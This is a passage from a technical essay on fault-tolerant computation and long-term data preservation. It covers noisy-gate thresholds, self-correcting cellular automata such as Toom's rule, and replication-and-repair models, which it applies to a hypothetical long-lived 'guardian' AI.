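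Von Neumann was less sure about the shuffling. He never proved that a fixed pattern of wires could keep errors independent, especially in a machine with feedback, where a signal can return to the gate it came from. His example was a NAND gate wired back to itself, which alternates between on and off. One misfire permanently shifts its rhythm. Without shuffling, a bundle of *N* such loops is *N* separate loops, each as fragile as one alone. He proposed a specific shuffling pattern, claiming only that it had a certain plausibility. It numbers the lines in binary and sends each line to the position given by moving the last digit of its number to the front.

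### The logarithmic price

Later work turned von Neumann's argument into a theorem. If a network has *L* gates and each fails with a probability of at most *e*, the chance that something goes wrong is at most *Le*. This bound is useless for a large network, because *Le* soon exceeds 1. The theorem, as Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, states it, is that for small enough *e* there is another network that

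- computes the same function,
- has at most a constant times *L* log *L* gates, and
- fails with a probability below a fixed level that is less than ½ and doesn't depend on *L*.

Pippenger credits von Neumann with a heuristic argument for this and the Soviet mathematicians Dobrushin and Ortyukov with the rigorous proof.

The logarithm comes from the width of the bundles. For the whole computation to be reliable, each of its *L* operations may fail with a probability of only about 1/*L*. The failure probability falls exponentially with the number of lines in a bundle, so that number has to grow as log *L*. The bundles for a computation with a trillion operations need to be only about twice as wide as those for one with a million.

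For some functions, no design can avoid the extra factor of log *L*. Dobrushin and Ortyukov (1977) argued this in *Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Self-correcting Arrangements of Unreliable Functional Elements*, but part of their proof was faulty. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a lower bound*, repaired it for the parity function, which says whether an even or odd number of inputs are on. Parity is hard to protect because its answer flips whenever any single input flips. If only *m* gates read a particular input, the chance that they all misread it is around *e*^*m*. With *n* inputs to get right, *m* has to grow roughly as log *n*.

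However, *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) showed that almost all functions need only a constant factor more gates when the gates are noisy. This result is of limited use because people build machines for the rare functions that have structure a designer can exploit. A typical function has no such structure, and with 100 inputs it needs something like 10²⁸ gates even if every gate is perfect.

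Computation is therefore more expensive to protect than storage, where a BCH code could preserve a petabyte for only 0.2% extra space. It would be convenient to compute directly on data in such a compact code. Krishna and Zémor (2025), in *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits*, proved that there is a serious obstacle. They looked at linear codes, the standard kind, and at a simple operation that flips one encoded bit if another encoded bit is 1. They showed that a family of codes can't have all of the following at once:

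- storage overhead that stays below a fixed multiple of the data,
- tolerance of more and more errors as the code gets larger, and
- a way to perform this operation in a small, fixed number of steps.

Roughly, if a computer can use an encoded bit in a few quick steps, then it must be able to recover that bit from a few physical bits, in many separate places. A code with that much repetition can't be compact. Krishna and Zémor came to the question from quantum computing, which has its own threshold theorem, but their result is about ordinary bits.

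Even so, a guardian could afford a factor that grows only with the logarithm of its workload.

### How much noise is too much

Von Neumann's limits of 0.0073 and 0.0107 came from his own constructions. The true threshold is the error rate below which *some* design works and above which none does. Researchers have found it exactly for several types of gate, but mostly for a restricted class of machines called formulas.

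In a formula, each gate's output goes to only one other gate, so the network is a tree. If two parts of the computation need the same intermediate result, the formula has to compute it twice. In a general circuit, one output can feed many gates, as in any real computer. Formulas are easier to analyse because the inputs to a gate come from separate branches, so their errors are independent. "Reliable" here means that the chance of a wrong answer stays below some fixed number less than ½, however complicated the function. That chance can't be made arbitrarily small, because a formula's answer comes from one noisy gate.

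Hajek and Weller showed that the threshold for formulas made of three-input gates is exactly 1/6, the same number von Neumann had found for a majority gate. If a function has enough inputs, at least one of them must pass through many layers of gates to reach the output. Hajek and Weller proved that at error rates of 1/6 or more, no three-input gate preserves that input better than a majority gate, and even majority gates lose it over many layers.

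For formulas of two-input NAND gates, Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found a threshold of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. Falk Unger later extended this to all two-input gates. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, settled the case of formulas whose gates have any odd number *k* of inputs. The threshold is

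½ − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2))

where C has the same meaning as in the formula for majority votes. With *k* = 3 this gives 1/6 again.

For general circuits, the maximum tolerable noise is known only to within a range. Every formula is also a circuit, so circuits can tolerate at least as much noise as formulas can. Evans and Schulman had earlier proved that no circuit works if *e* is ½ − 1/(2√*k*) or more. This is because each gate passes on at most (1 − 2*e*)² of the information, while going back one layer multiplies the number of paths to an input by at most *k*. If *k*(1 − 2*e*)² is 1 or less, the extra paths can't make up for the loss.

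| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold for formulas | Error rate at which no circuit works |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

The threshold for circuits lies between the last two columns. Shutty, Wootters and Hayden knew of no set of gates for which circuits do better than formulas when they wrote *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2020).

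Tan, Ho and Chuang (2024), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, studied signals that can take more than two values. In one of their designs, the gates have two inputs and the signals have three values: 0, 1 and a third that flags an error. Formulas of these gates can compute reliably at error rates up to 1/6, nearly double the 8.9% limit for two-valued signals. The comparison slightly favors the new design because Tan and colleagues assume that a misfire is equally likely to produce either of the two wrong values, so half of the misfires that hit a 0 or a 1 produce the error flag instead of the opposite bit.

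None of these thresholds is a practical obstacle for a guardian made of ordinary electronics, since a chip whose gates failed 1% of the time, let alone 16%, would be unusable. Whether real failures match the theorems' assumptions matters more.

### What the theorems take for granted

Every result above assumes that faults are independent, or close to it. Von Neumann admitted that real malfunctions would depend on the state of the machine and on each other, but he assumed full independence because it was simpler. Pippenger's 1986 version requires only that each gate work with at least a certain probability, about 98.4% in his main example, whatever the other gates have done. This allows some correlation, but not events like a power surge, during which a gate's chance of working might be close to zero.

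When the calculated risk is this low, even a slight departure from independence can raise it greatly. Suppose one misfire in a billion in the three-line machine with very good gates also corrupts a second line of the same bundle. Each operation uses six gates, so you would expect nearly 100 malfunctions over a billion years, whereas the calculation that assumed independence gave a 1 in 2,300 chance of even one. Adding lines helps only if the shared fault doesn't spread to them too.

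The theorems also hold only if the error rate stays below a known limit. Von Neumann called a constant error rate *e* unrealistic, because the rate could depend on a gate's inputs, history and surroundings, and could differ from one gate to the next. If heat or ageing raised the gate error rate in his multiplexed machine from 0.5% to 1.1%, no bundle of wires would be wide enough to make its output reliable. The theory also assumes that the wiring is faultless.

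Gates that are *better* than expected can also cause problems. Hajek and Weller's design for error rates up to 1/6 works only if every gate fails at exactly the known rate. If the designer knows only that the rate is at most *e*, Hajek and Weller could guarantee reliable computation only for *e* below 0.08415. Shutty and colleagues cite Unger's result that fault-tolerant computation gets harder if an adversary can reduce the noise in some gates but not others. This is unlikely to matter for hardware with error rates far below the threshold.

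Finally, the original design has to be correct, because von Neumann's procedure reproduces whatever the design computes. The procedure starts with a design for perfect gates, then replaces each line with a bundle and each gate with a multiplexed version of itself. If a guardian's designers set the wrong cutoff for deciding that a laboratory is dangerous, all 14,000 lines would carry the same wrong verdict. If a few lines misfired and showed the right verdict, the restoring stage would change them back.

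## Memories that correct themselves indefinitely

Von Neumann's circuits take in signals, process them and deliver an answer. A guardian also has to keep information indefinitely, while every part that stores, checks or repairs it continues to make errors.

Comparing whole machines occasionally may not be enough. Peter Gács points out in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that if two computers made of unreliable parts run side by side, both will probably go wrong before the next comparison. Finnveden's daily reset avoids this only because bit flips are rare in his example. With less reliable parts, correction has to run constantly throughout the machine.

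### Wiring that must not fail

Multiplexing spreads correction through the whole machine, but it depends on a shuffled pattern of wires. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, notes that von Neumann had to assume this pattern was immune to errors. The pattern also can't fit into three-dimensional space with wires of a fixed length, so a bigger machine needs longer wires. Gács and Reif (1988), in *A Simple Three-Dimensional Real-Time Reliable Cellular Array*, consider it natural to assume that a wire's output gets closer to a coin flip as the wire gets longer. If so, widening the bundles to make the machine safer would also raise its error rate, eventually past the threshold.

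A cellular automaton avoids the problem. It is a grid of identical cells, each in one of a few states, such as 0 or 1. At every clock tick, all the cells update by the same rule, and each cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of a few neighbours. The connections are short and follow the same pattern everywhere, so there is no elaborate wiring plan to protect. Noise makes each update go wrong with probability at most *e*.

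The simplest use of such a grid is to store a single bit by setting every cell to 0 or every cell to 1. The memory works as long as most cells still have the original value.

### Why voting fails on a line

Put the cells in a row and let each one take the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. This removes a single wrong cell at once. But two wrong cells side by side outvote the correct neighbour on either side, so they survive, and so does any longer island:

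```
0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0
```

At the left edge of an island of wrong 1s, a 0 sits next to a 1. The left edge of a correct region of 1s next to wrong 0s looks the same, so a rule that uses only nearby cells has to treat both cases alike.

A lopsided rule doesn't help either. The boundary "01" has to move right relative to the boundary "10" to shrink an island of 1s, but left to shrink an island of 0s. No rule can do both if each kind of boundary has its own fixed speed.

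Under majority voting, noise moves the two ends of an island back and forth at random. The island may eventually vanish, but the average wait is infinite, and new islands appear in the meantime. Gács estimates that the stored bit is lost after about 1/*e*² steps, where *e* is the chance that a cell goes wrong in one update, however long the line is. If each cell goes wrong once in a million updates and updates a billion times a second, the bit lasts about 17 minutes.

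### Toom's rule

A simple majority vote still fails on a flat grid. Suppose each cell takes the majority value among itself and its four nearest neighbours. In a two-by-two block of wrong cells, each cell has two wrong neighbours, so three of its five votes are wrong and the rule never removes the block. *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (Swart, Szabó and Toninelli, 2022) gives this example.

Random noise can help wear such islands down, but only slowly. Gács, in *Reliably computing cellular automata*, explains that a disc of wrong cells with radius *r* shrinks at a speed of about 1/*r*. If the noise favours the wrong value, it also pushes the disc's edge outward at a speed of about *e*, whatever the disc's size. With *e* at 1%, any disc with a radius above about 100 cells will grow until it fills the grid.

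The mathematician Andrei Toom proved that a lopsided vote solves the problem. Under Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Here is what happens to a three-by-three island of 1s, with north at the top and 0s on all sides:

```
Start    Step 1   Step 2   Step 3   Step 4   Step 5
1 1 1    1 1 0    1 0 0    0 0 0    0 0 0    0 0 0
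1 1 1    1 1 1    1 1 0    1 0 0    0 0 0    0 0 0
1 1 1    1 1 1    1 1 1    1 1 0    1 0 0    0 0 0
```

In the first step, the cell in the northeastern corner has 0s to its north and east, so it becomes 0. Every other cell in the island has a 1 to its north or east, which makes a majority with its own 1, so it stays 1. The 0s just outside the island have at most one 1 among their three votes, so the island doesn't spread. The second step removes the two cells that the first step exposed, and each later step removes the next diagonal. A square with sides of *n* cells disappears in 2*n* − 1 steps.

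The island's edge retreats at the same speed whatever the island's size, so weak noise can slow the retreat but not reverse it, even if every error favours the wrong value. An island of 0s among 1s shrinks in the same way, so the rule works without information about which value is correct.

The memory works well if cells always vote toward the same corner, whichever of the four it is, but Swart and colleagues conjecture that it fails if each cell picks a corner at random at every step.

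Toom then proved a general theorem about monotone rules, in which changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. If such a rule removes every finite island of wrong cells when there is no noise, it keeps the memory intact under weak enough noise. If it leaves even one finite island in place, noise of any strength destroys the memory when it always favours the wrong value.

In *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours*, Swart, Szabó and Toninelli (2025) proved that the noise limit for Toom's rule is at least 1 in 12,000, improving on the bound of about 1 in 10 billion from their earlier work. They estimated from simulations that the limit is about 5.3%.

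### Infinite and finite grids

On an infinite grid, Toom's rule preserves a bit forever if the noise level *e* is low enough. Some cells are wrong at any moment, but the chance that a particular cell is wrong never rises above a small multiple of *e*. *A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) gives an explicit bound of 96*e*, valid if *e* is below about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

No finite grid can correct its errors indefinitely, because there is always a tiny chance that noise flips every cell in the same step, and given enough time this will happen. The storage time of a grid of *n* cells can therefore grow at most exponentially with *n*.

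Toom's original proof showed only that the storage time under his rule grows at least in proportion to the grid's width, *m*. In 1988, Piotr Berman and Janos Simon improved this lower bound to 2^(*cm*), where *c* is a positive constant that depends on the noise.

The width matters because Toom's rule can't remove some shapes of error. Theorists usually join opposite edges of a finite grid so that every cell has a full set of neighbours. A straight band of wrong cells that runs around such a grid has no northeastern corner, so the rule doesn't correct it. Gács's proof traces each wrong cell back to a connected set of earlier faults. A set big enough to reach around the grid must include at least *m*/12 faults, and the chance of that falls exponentially as *m* grows.

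Like the six backup copies, a grid of fixed size can last a billion years but not forever. Adding a fixed number of rows and columns multiplies the guaranteed lifetime by a fixed factor.

The explicit numbers are much weaker than the general result. Gács's bound for a finite grid becomes useful only if a cell fails less than about once in 5 × 10³⁶ updates. A cell that fails once in 10¹⁵ updates easily meets his condition for an infinite grid, but its error rate is more than 21 orders of magnitude too high for the finite bound to be useful.

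Real grids almost certainly do far better than this. *Protecting information via probabilistic cellular automata* (2023) reports simulations of the sweep rule, which is identical to Toom's rule on a square grid. In these simulations, mainly on triangular grids, the storage time grew exponentially with the grid's width over a range of noise levels. Simulations can only measure storage times short enough to observe, so a billion-year figure would be extrapolated from much smaller grids.

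### A computer made of self-correcting planes

A guardian has to compute as well as remember. A single line of cells can carry out any computation if no errors occur, and Gács and Reif made such a machine reliable by adding two dimensions.

They replace each cell of the line with a square plane of *m* × *m* cells, all in the same state. A machine with 1,000 cells becomes a stack of 1,000 planes. Each step has two parts:

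1. Every plane applies Toom's rule, which removes islands of error.
2. Each cell applies the original computer's rule, using its own state and the states of the matching cells in the planes on either side.

The machine takes no more steps than the original. If the original has *K* cells and runs for *T* steps, then with Berman and Simon's improvement, *m* needs to grow only as log(*KT*), so the number of copies of each cell is proportional to log²(*KT*). For a machine with a million cells that performs a billion steps a second, running for a billion years instead of one hour requires planes about 1.7 times as wide, with 2.9 times as many cells.

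Gács and Reif's original proof required an error rate below 10⁻²⁸, which they called ridiculously small. They cite computer experiments by Charles Bennett in which Toom's rule worked at error rates up to about 5%.

The machine also has a heat problem. Correcting errors produces heat, and in a solid block of cells the heat from the middle has no separate way out. Gács concludes that nobody could build an arbitrarily large machine of this kind. This doesn't rule out one big enough to last a billion years, since the planes grow so slowly.

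Another weakness is that updating all the cells at once requires a clock that is immune to noise, as Lake and Ro (2025) point out in *Squeezing codes*. They tested four new rules for flat grids, all of which provably preserve a bit if the cells update together. When the cells updated at random times in simulations, three of the rules still worked, but the fourth quickly scrambled the memory even without noise. Toom's rule can also preserve a bit without a shared clock, as Lawrence Gray proved in 1999.

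### Gács's hierarchy on a line

In 1986, Gács proved that a line of noisy cells can store a bit indefinitely, which many researchers had believed impossible for years. His construction was based on ideas from Georgii Kurdyumov.

The cells form blocks called colonies. Each cell stores some data, its address within the colony and a counter that keeps it in step with the others. The cells in a colony simulate one cell of a second, more reliable automaton. They store the simulated cell's state in an error-correcting code and take many steps to carry out one of its updates. The simulated cells form colonies of their own, which simulate a third automaton, and so on.

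Each level can repair an isolated fault in the level below, so a simulated cell goes wrong only if two faults occur close together. This roughly squares the error rate at every level. If we ignore the number of places where a pair of faults could occur, an error rate of 1 in a million becomes 1 in a trillion at the second level and 1 in 10²⁴ at the third.

The colonies exist only as data in the cells, so noise can destroy the organisation that is supposed to correct its errors. If a cell's address conflicts with its neighbours' addresses, the cell empties itself, and the neighbours later rebuild it. The rules must also handle a worse case, in which faults wipe out two colonies and leave, in the middle of the gap, one colony that looks normal from the inside.

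The 1986 version multiplies both the number of cells and the number of steps by a fixed power of the logarithm of the computation's size. Gács's later version works without a shared clock. It can compute with only a constant factor more space, though its known time overhead grows slightly faster than any fixed power of a logarithm. It can also store a long message instead of one bit, for a time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of cells.

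These proofs show that such a machine is possible, but nobody has come close to building one. Lake and Ro report that the automaton's complexity has made even simulating it too daunting. Gács (2023) says in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* that finding a simpler example is still an open challenge.

### Taylor's reliable memories

A machine that only has to store data can need much less redundancy. In *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968), Taylor showed that a memory can be as reliable as you like even if the circuits that correct it are unreliable too. The number of components per stored bit stays below a fixed limit, however large the memory is.

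Taylor used low-density parity-check codes. As in the Hamming code, each check covers a group of bits that should contain an even number of 1s, but here every check covers only a few bits and every bit belongs to only a few checks. Chilappagari and Vasic (2007), in *Reliable Memories Built from Unreliable Components Based on Expander Graphs*, describe a version that works like this:

1. For each bit, every check that covers it works out from the other bits in the group what the bit ought to be.
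2. The bit takes the majority value of these estimates.
3. The memory repeats this at regular intervals.

Correcting one bit takes the same small number of gates whatever the size of the memory, so faulty gates can add only a limited number of new errors with each correction. If each bit belongs to five checks and each check covers ten bits, a memory of any size needs roughly 100 components per stored bit.

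The memory's contents are never completely free of errors, because the gates that write the corrections can also fail. Chilappagari and Vasic count the memory as intact if a perfect decoder could still recover the original data from it. They prove that it stays intact forever if the share of parts failing in each cycle never exceeds a fixed limit, wherever the failures occur. In a finite memory with random faults, the share will eventually exceed that limit. According to Gács, the number of steps that Taylor's design lasts grows as a power of the memory's size, and Kuznetsov later made the growth exponential.

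Taylor's design needs much less hardware than the machine made of planes, but it brings back von Neumann's wiring problem. The bits in one check can be far apart, so the design needs long wires in an intricate pattern.

### Which faults these results cover

In all of the grid constructions, a fault puts a cell in the wrong state for one step, and then the cell goes back to following its rule. The constructions don't cover a cell that burns out and stays at 1 forever. Taylor did consider permanent failures, but only with someone regularly replacing the broken parts.

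The noise also has to be weak and local. The theorems for Toom's rule and Gács's constructions require the chance of any particular set of *k* updates all going wrong to be at most *e*^*k*. This allows for biased errors and some dependence between them, but not for an event that hits a large area at once. With *e* at 1 in 12,000, the chance of 100 neighbouring cells failing together would have to be below 1 in 10⁴⁰⁷, a limit that a single overheating cabinet could easily break.

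The update rule can never change. Gács built the program for his hierarchy into the rule because noise could have altered a program stored in the cells. He exempts only this rule and some short connections, repeated in every cell, from error, which is a big improvement on von Neumann's need to exempt a huge wiring diagram. But a guardian running on ordinary software would store its rules as data, which faults or its own upgrades could change.

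## Replacing failed copies

Hardware sometimes breaks permanently, so a guardian AI also has to replace whole copies as they fail. The speed of replacement matters at least as much as the number of copies.

### Copies that nobody replaces

Suppose there are *n* copies, and each one fails at a constant rate *r*, independently of the others. A single copy then lasts 1/*r* on average. While *k* copies remain, the next loss comes at the combined rate *kr*, so the average wait for it is 1/(*kr*). Adding up the waits, from all *n* copies down to the last one, gives the mean time to failure, the average time until every copy is gone:

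mean time to failure = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) / r

If a copy lasts three years on average, two copies last 4.5 years, three last 5.5 and ten last 8.8. A million copies would last about 43 years. The average lifetime of the whole set grows only as the logarithm of the number of copies, so reaching a billion years would take a number of copies about 145 million digits long.

This is consistent with the formula μ^*N* because the formula applies to a fixed period, and without replacement the period keeps getting longer. Over ten years, each of these copies has a 96% chance of failing, and the chance that five of them all fail is 83%.

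Voting copies do even worse. If nothing but a majority vote can tell a good copy from a bad one, three copies need two good ones to work. The mean time to failure is the wait for the first loss plus the wait for the second:

1/(3r) + 1/(2r) = 5/(6r)

A voting trio without repair lasts 2.5 years on average, compared with three years for a single copy. The trio is more reliable early on, with a 0.22% chance of failing in the first month, compared with 2.7% for the single copy. After about two years, the single copy is more likely to be still working, so triplication without repair helps with short jobs but not long ones.

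### What replacement adds

Now suppose the system replaces each failed copy at a rate *m*, so that a replacement takes 1/*m* on average, and it can work on several replacements at once. It loses everything only if the last good copy fails while all the others are still out of action. When replacement is much faster than failure, you can work out how often this happens as follows:

1. Each copy is out of action for a fraction of the time close to *r*/*m*.
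2. The chance that a particular set of *n* − 1 copies is out of action at the same moment is therefore (*r*/*m*)^(*n*−1).
3. The one remaining copy fails at rate *r*, and any of the *n* copies could be the one that remains.

Total loss therefore happens at a rate of *nr*(*r*/*m*)^(*n*−1), and the mean time to failure is the inverse of that:

mean time to failure ≈ m^(n−1) / (n r^n)

Pâris, Schwarz and Long (2006) use the same kind of shortcut for storage systems. They look at the steady state of a system that repeatedly fails and is repaired, which avoids solving a set of differential equations.

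If each copy fails on average once every three years and the system replaces it in a day, then *r* is 1/3 per year and *m* is 365 per year. A system with two copies lasts about 1,600 years on average, with three 1.2 million, with four nearly a billion, and with five nearly a trillion. With five copies, the hazard rate is about 1 in 870 billion per year, which is below the guardian's target of 1 in 100 billion. The chance of surviving a billion years is 99.9% with five copies and 36% with four.

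Without replacement, five of these same flimsy copies would have lasted less than seven years as a group. The formula raises the speed of replacement to the power *n* − 1, so if the five-copy system takes ten days to replace a copy instead of one day, its average lifetime falls by a factor of nearly 10,000.

| Average time to replace a copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,600 years | 1.2 million years | 870 billion years |
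| 10 days | 170 years | 12,000 years | 90 million years |
| 30 days | 59 years | 1,500 years | 1.2 million years |
| 1 year | 9 years | 25 years | 230 years |
| Never | 4.5 years | 5.5 years | 6.9 years |

The table comes from solving the model exactly, since the short formula is inaccurate when replacement is slow.

### Damage that goes unnoticed

Data is at greater risk from the moment a copy fails, which may be long before anyone notices. In Baker and colleagues' model of mirrored disks, any fault opens a window of vulnerability, during which a fault in the other copy destroys the data. The window for a visible fault is the repair time, but a latent fault must first be detected, so its window also includes the detection time.

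Let *V* and *L* be the average times between visible and latent faults, and let *w*_V and *w*_L be the lengths of the two windows. The rate of data loss is then

(w_V / V + w_L / L) × (1/V + 1/L)

The first bracket is the fraction of time the pair spends in a window of vulnerability, and the second is the rate at which another fault arrives.

In their example, visible faults come 1.4 million hours apart and take 20 minutes to repair. If those were the only faults, the pair would last hundreds of millions of years on average. Latent faults that nobody looks for cut this to 32 years. These faults are never repaired, so in the model a second fault is certain to follow, and the 32 years is the average wait for the first latent fault.

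Even with three checks a year, almost all the time between a latent fault in the pair and its repair was spent waiting for the next check. The repair itself took only 20 minutes, so speeding it up would have made almost no difference.

Baker and colleagues also found that extra copies on consumer disks were a better use of money than more reliable disks, if the copies were independent enough. At 2005 prices, an enterprise disk cost about 14 times as much per byte as a consumer disk, but only reduced the chance of a visible fault within five years from 7% to 3%. They also favour disks over tapes in a vault, because people have to fetch and mount a tape to check it, and both the handling and the reading can damage it.

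The same calculation can be applied to the guardian's five copies. Suppose each copy still fails once in three years on average, but silently, and the system audits all five on the same day and instantly replaces any that have failed. The system loses everything if all five fail between two audits. Its average lifetime is about 550 years with yearly audits, 5.4 million with monthly audits and 1.8 billion with weekly audits. Even the weekly schedule gives only a 57% chance of lasting a billion years. Auditing the copies at unrelated times would make total loss about a third as likely, because long-undetected failures would be less likely to overlap.

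An audit also has to cover everything. Altman and Landau (2024), in *Selecting Efficient and Reliable Preservation Strategies*, warn against checking a random sample of documents each time. If an archive checks a new random tenth of its documents every month, about 28% will go a whole year without a check. Checking the documents in order takes no more effort and covers all of them.

### A number of copies that grows with time

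Any fixed number of copies eventually fails, but Sandberg and Armstrong found that there is some chance of surviving forever if the number of copies grows even as slowly as the logarithm of time.

Let μ be the yearly chance that one copy perishes, under the same assumptions as before, and let *N*(*t*) be the number of copies in year *t*. The probability of surviving forever is the product of 1 − μ^*N*(*t*) over every year *t*. The proof that this can be above zero is short:

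1. The chance of *ever* losing everything after a given year is at most the sum of μ^*N*(*t*) over the years that follow.
2. If the sum over all years is finite, then beyond some year the remaining terms add up to less than 1. The chance of getting through all of those later years is therefore above zero. So is the chance of getting through the limited number of years before them, and multiplying the two gives a number above zero.
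3. Now let *N*(*t*) = log_a *t*, which means adding one copy each time the elapsed time is multiplied by *a*. Then μ^*N*(*t*) equals *t*^(−*s*), where *s* = ln(1/μ)/ln *a*.
4. The sum of *t*^(−*s*) over all years is finite if *s* is greater than 1, which means that *a* has to be less than 1/μ.

The formula log_a *t* gives no copies in the first year. Starting with a few extra copies fixes this, and neither the extra copies nor rounding to whole numbers affects whether the sum is finite.

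Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year. The guardian keeps two copies for the first nine years, three from year 10 to year 99, four from year 100 to year 999, and so on. The first nine years carry a total risk of 9 × 1/10,000, or 0.0009. The next 90 years carry 90 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.00009, and each later period carries a tenth of the risk of the one before. The risks add up to 0.001, so the guardian has a 99.9% chance of surviving forever. It needs only 11 copies at a billion years and 14 at a trillion.

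However, the number of copies can grow too slowly. If the guardian adds a copy only when the elapsed time has grown a hundredfold, then *a* equals 1/μ. The first 99 years carry a risk of about 1%, as do the next 9,900 years and every stretch after that. These risks add up without limit, so the guardian is certain to fail eventually, although it would have a 96% chance of reaching a billion years.

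Eubanks had earlier studied a faster schedule, which starts with one copy and adds another every year. Even if each copy has a 50% chance of failing in any year, the chance of surviving forever is 28.9%. Nearly all the danger comes at the start, since the chance of surviving the first four years is already only 31%.

Sandberg and Armstrong also estimate how much copying their scheme needs, but their formula seems to contain an error. It multiplies the number of copies by μ, the fraction destroyed, when it should use the fraction that survives. As written, it implies that each copy must turn into about 1/μ copies every year. At a 1% loss rate, that would be 100 copies, and a lower loss rate would require even more.

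The correct version is easy to derive. After a year's losses, (1 − μ)*N*(*t*) copies remain on average. If each survivor has to become *R* copies, counting itself, then *R*(1 − μ)*N*(*t*) must equal *N*(*t* + 1), so

R = N(t + 1) / ((1 − μ) N(t))

Over time, the number of copies barely changes from year to year, and *R* settles at 1/(1 − μ). With a 1% loss rate, that means one new copy a year for every 99 survivors. A guardian with 11 copies would need a new one about every nine years. The mistake doesn't affect the main theorem, but it makes the scheme seem to need far more replacements than it does.

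The physical limits on copying are a long way off too. Sandberg and Armstrong note that the speed of light stops the number of copies from growing faster than the cube of time, which still allows logarithmic growth. Eventually, matter may become too unstable to store anything. The much more immediate problem is that the copies may not fail independently, and any constant chance of losing them all at once makes eventual failure certain again.

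### Why storage engineers distrust these figures

A copy that fails once in three years is unreliable by the standards of ordinary disks. The cloud storage company Backblaze reported that 1.36% of its hard drives failed in 2025, across a fleet of 344,196. With that failure rate and one-day replacement, the formula gives three disks an average life of 18 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed and not a credible estimate.

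Failure rates aren't constant. In the last quarter of 2025, one of Backblaze's drive models failed at a yearly rate of 10.29%. The company had 1,073 of these drives, all about seven and a half years old and in one part of a data centre. Staff ruled out temperature and suspected vibration. Another model had reached 16.95% in the previous quarter, which Backblaze connected to firmware work with the manufacturer.

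Failure rates also vary by brand. Tom's Hardware's *Peer-reviewed study of 443,000 Backblaze hard drives ranks HGST most reliable* reports that Seagate and Toshiba drives failed at roughly twice the rate of WD and HGST drives. Because the formula raises the failure rate to the power *n*, doubling that rate cuts the calculated lifetime of five copies by a factor of 32.

The best-known criticism of such calculations is *Mean time to meaningless* (2010). Greenan, Plank and Wylie object that the mean time to data loss is an average over an infinite future, while the owner of a storage system wants to know what will happen in the next ten years. The designers of one archive calculated a mean of 1,400 years, far longer than anyone would run the system.

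Rosenthal's *Keeping Bits Safe* (2010) shows how a long mean time to data loss can hide an unacceptable risk of early failure. Sun Microsystems claimed a mean of 2.4 million years for one of its products. If three of ten such machines lost data in the first year, four after 2.4 million years and three after 4.8 million, the average would match Sun's claim despite a 30% chance of losing data in the first year.

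Greenan and colleagues also think the underlying model is wrong. It assumes constant failure rates, but real disks wear out. In the model, repairing one disk makes all the others as good as new. If a second disk fails while the first is being rebuilt, the model discards the progress made on the first. This last error makes the system look less reliable than it is, so the errors don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

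They also object that the mean time to data loss doesn't measure how much data is lost. For an array of eight disks, they calculated a mean of 37.6 years, but the expected loss over ten years in simulations was only about 14 bytes per usable terabyte. They prefer to use the expected loss. That is surely the better measure for a photo archive, but even 14 wrong bytes might ruin a guardian's goal specification, so the chance of *any* loss still matters.

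Other researchers disagree about how bad the standard formulas are. Amer compared them with exact solutions of the models they came from and found that they usually gave good long-term estimates for arrays that get repaired, but were too pessimistic about the short term. This supports the algebra, but it doesn't test the formulas against real disks. Resch and Volvovski (2013), in *Reliability Models for Highly Fault-tolerant Storage Systems*, found that the common model works for arrays that can survive one failure but not for those that can survive more, such as triple replication. A guardian with five copies would be in the second group.

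Rosenthal considers whether the reliability in Sun's figure could be measured instead, imagining a company that sells $10 billion worth of such machines over ten years and monitors each one for its whole working life. After 20 years, the company would have about two million machine-years of data, which is less than one average lifetime.

Measurements of real storage systems are not encouraging. Rosenthal describes a test in which CERN, the European physics laboratory, wrote about 97 petabytes to its storage systems and checked them over six months. About 192 million bytes had changed without any recorded error, and two-thirds of the damage was permanent. He calculated that storage of this kind would have to improve at least a billionfold to keep a petabyte for a century. A study of 1.5 million drives in NetApp's systems found more than 400,000 silent corruptions over 41 months. The systems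 detected over 30,000 of these only while rebuilding a failed disk, when they had already lost some redundancy.

Redundancy is very good at producing improvements as large as a billionfold. If CERN's errors were independent, three copies with checksums, compared twice a year, would have less than a 1 in 300 million chance of losing any part of a petabyte in a century. Rosenthal doubts that real copies could be this reliable. The software that copies and checks the data has bugs, identical systems can all damage the same data, and nobody knows the rates of the different causes of loss. He also worries that a more expensive archive is more likely to lose its funding. In 2008, keeping one copy of a petabyte on disk cost about $1 million a year. Cost seems a less serious problem for a guardian, whose crucial files could be quite small.

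Altman and Landau tried to account for more of these threats by running hundreds of thousands of simulations. The simulations covered damaged disk sectors, local problems such as failed air conditioning, the collapse of whole storage providers, and shocks that hit several providers together. When disk errors were the only threat, three copies audited yearly did better than five unaudited copies, and five copies audited yearly kept a collection almost completely safe for a century.

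Once providers could fail, five copies with yearly audits protected the collection only if providers had a half-life of at least eight to ten years, and the paper puts the half-life of real companies at no more than a decade. Shocks did the most damage. When a single shock could remove three providers, even nine copies with monthly audits were not enough, although eight copies with weekly audits might have been. These last simulations covered only ten years.

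LOCKSS is a system in which libraries hold copies of the same digital material and check them against each other. Its team says that about seven copies seems reasonably safe for that system. People often quote this as a general rule, but Rosenthal, who helped build LOCKSS, says this is a mistake because the number comes from experience rather than data and makes sense only for a particular set of threats.

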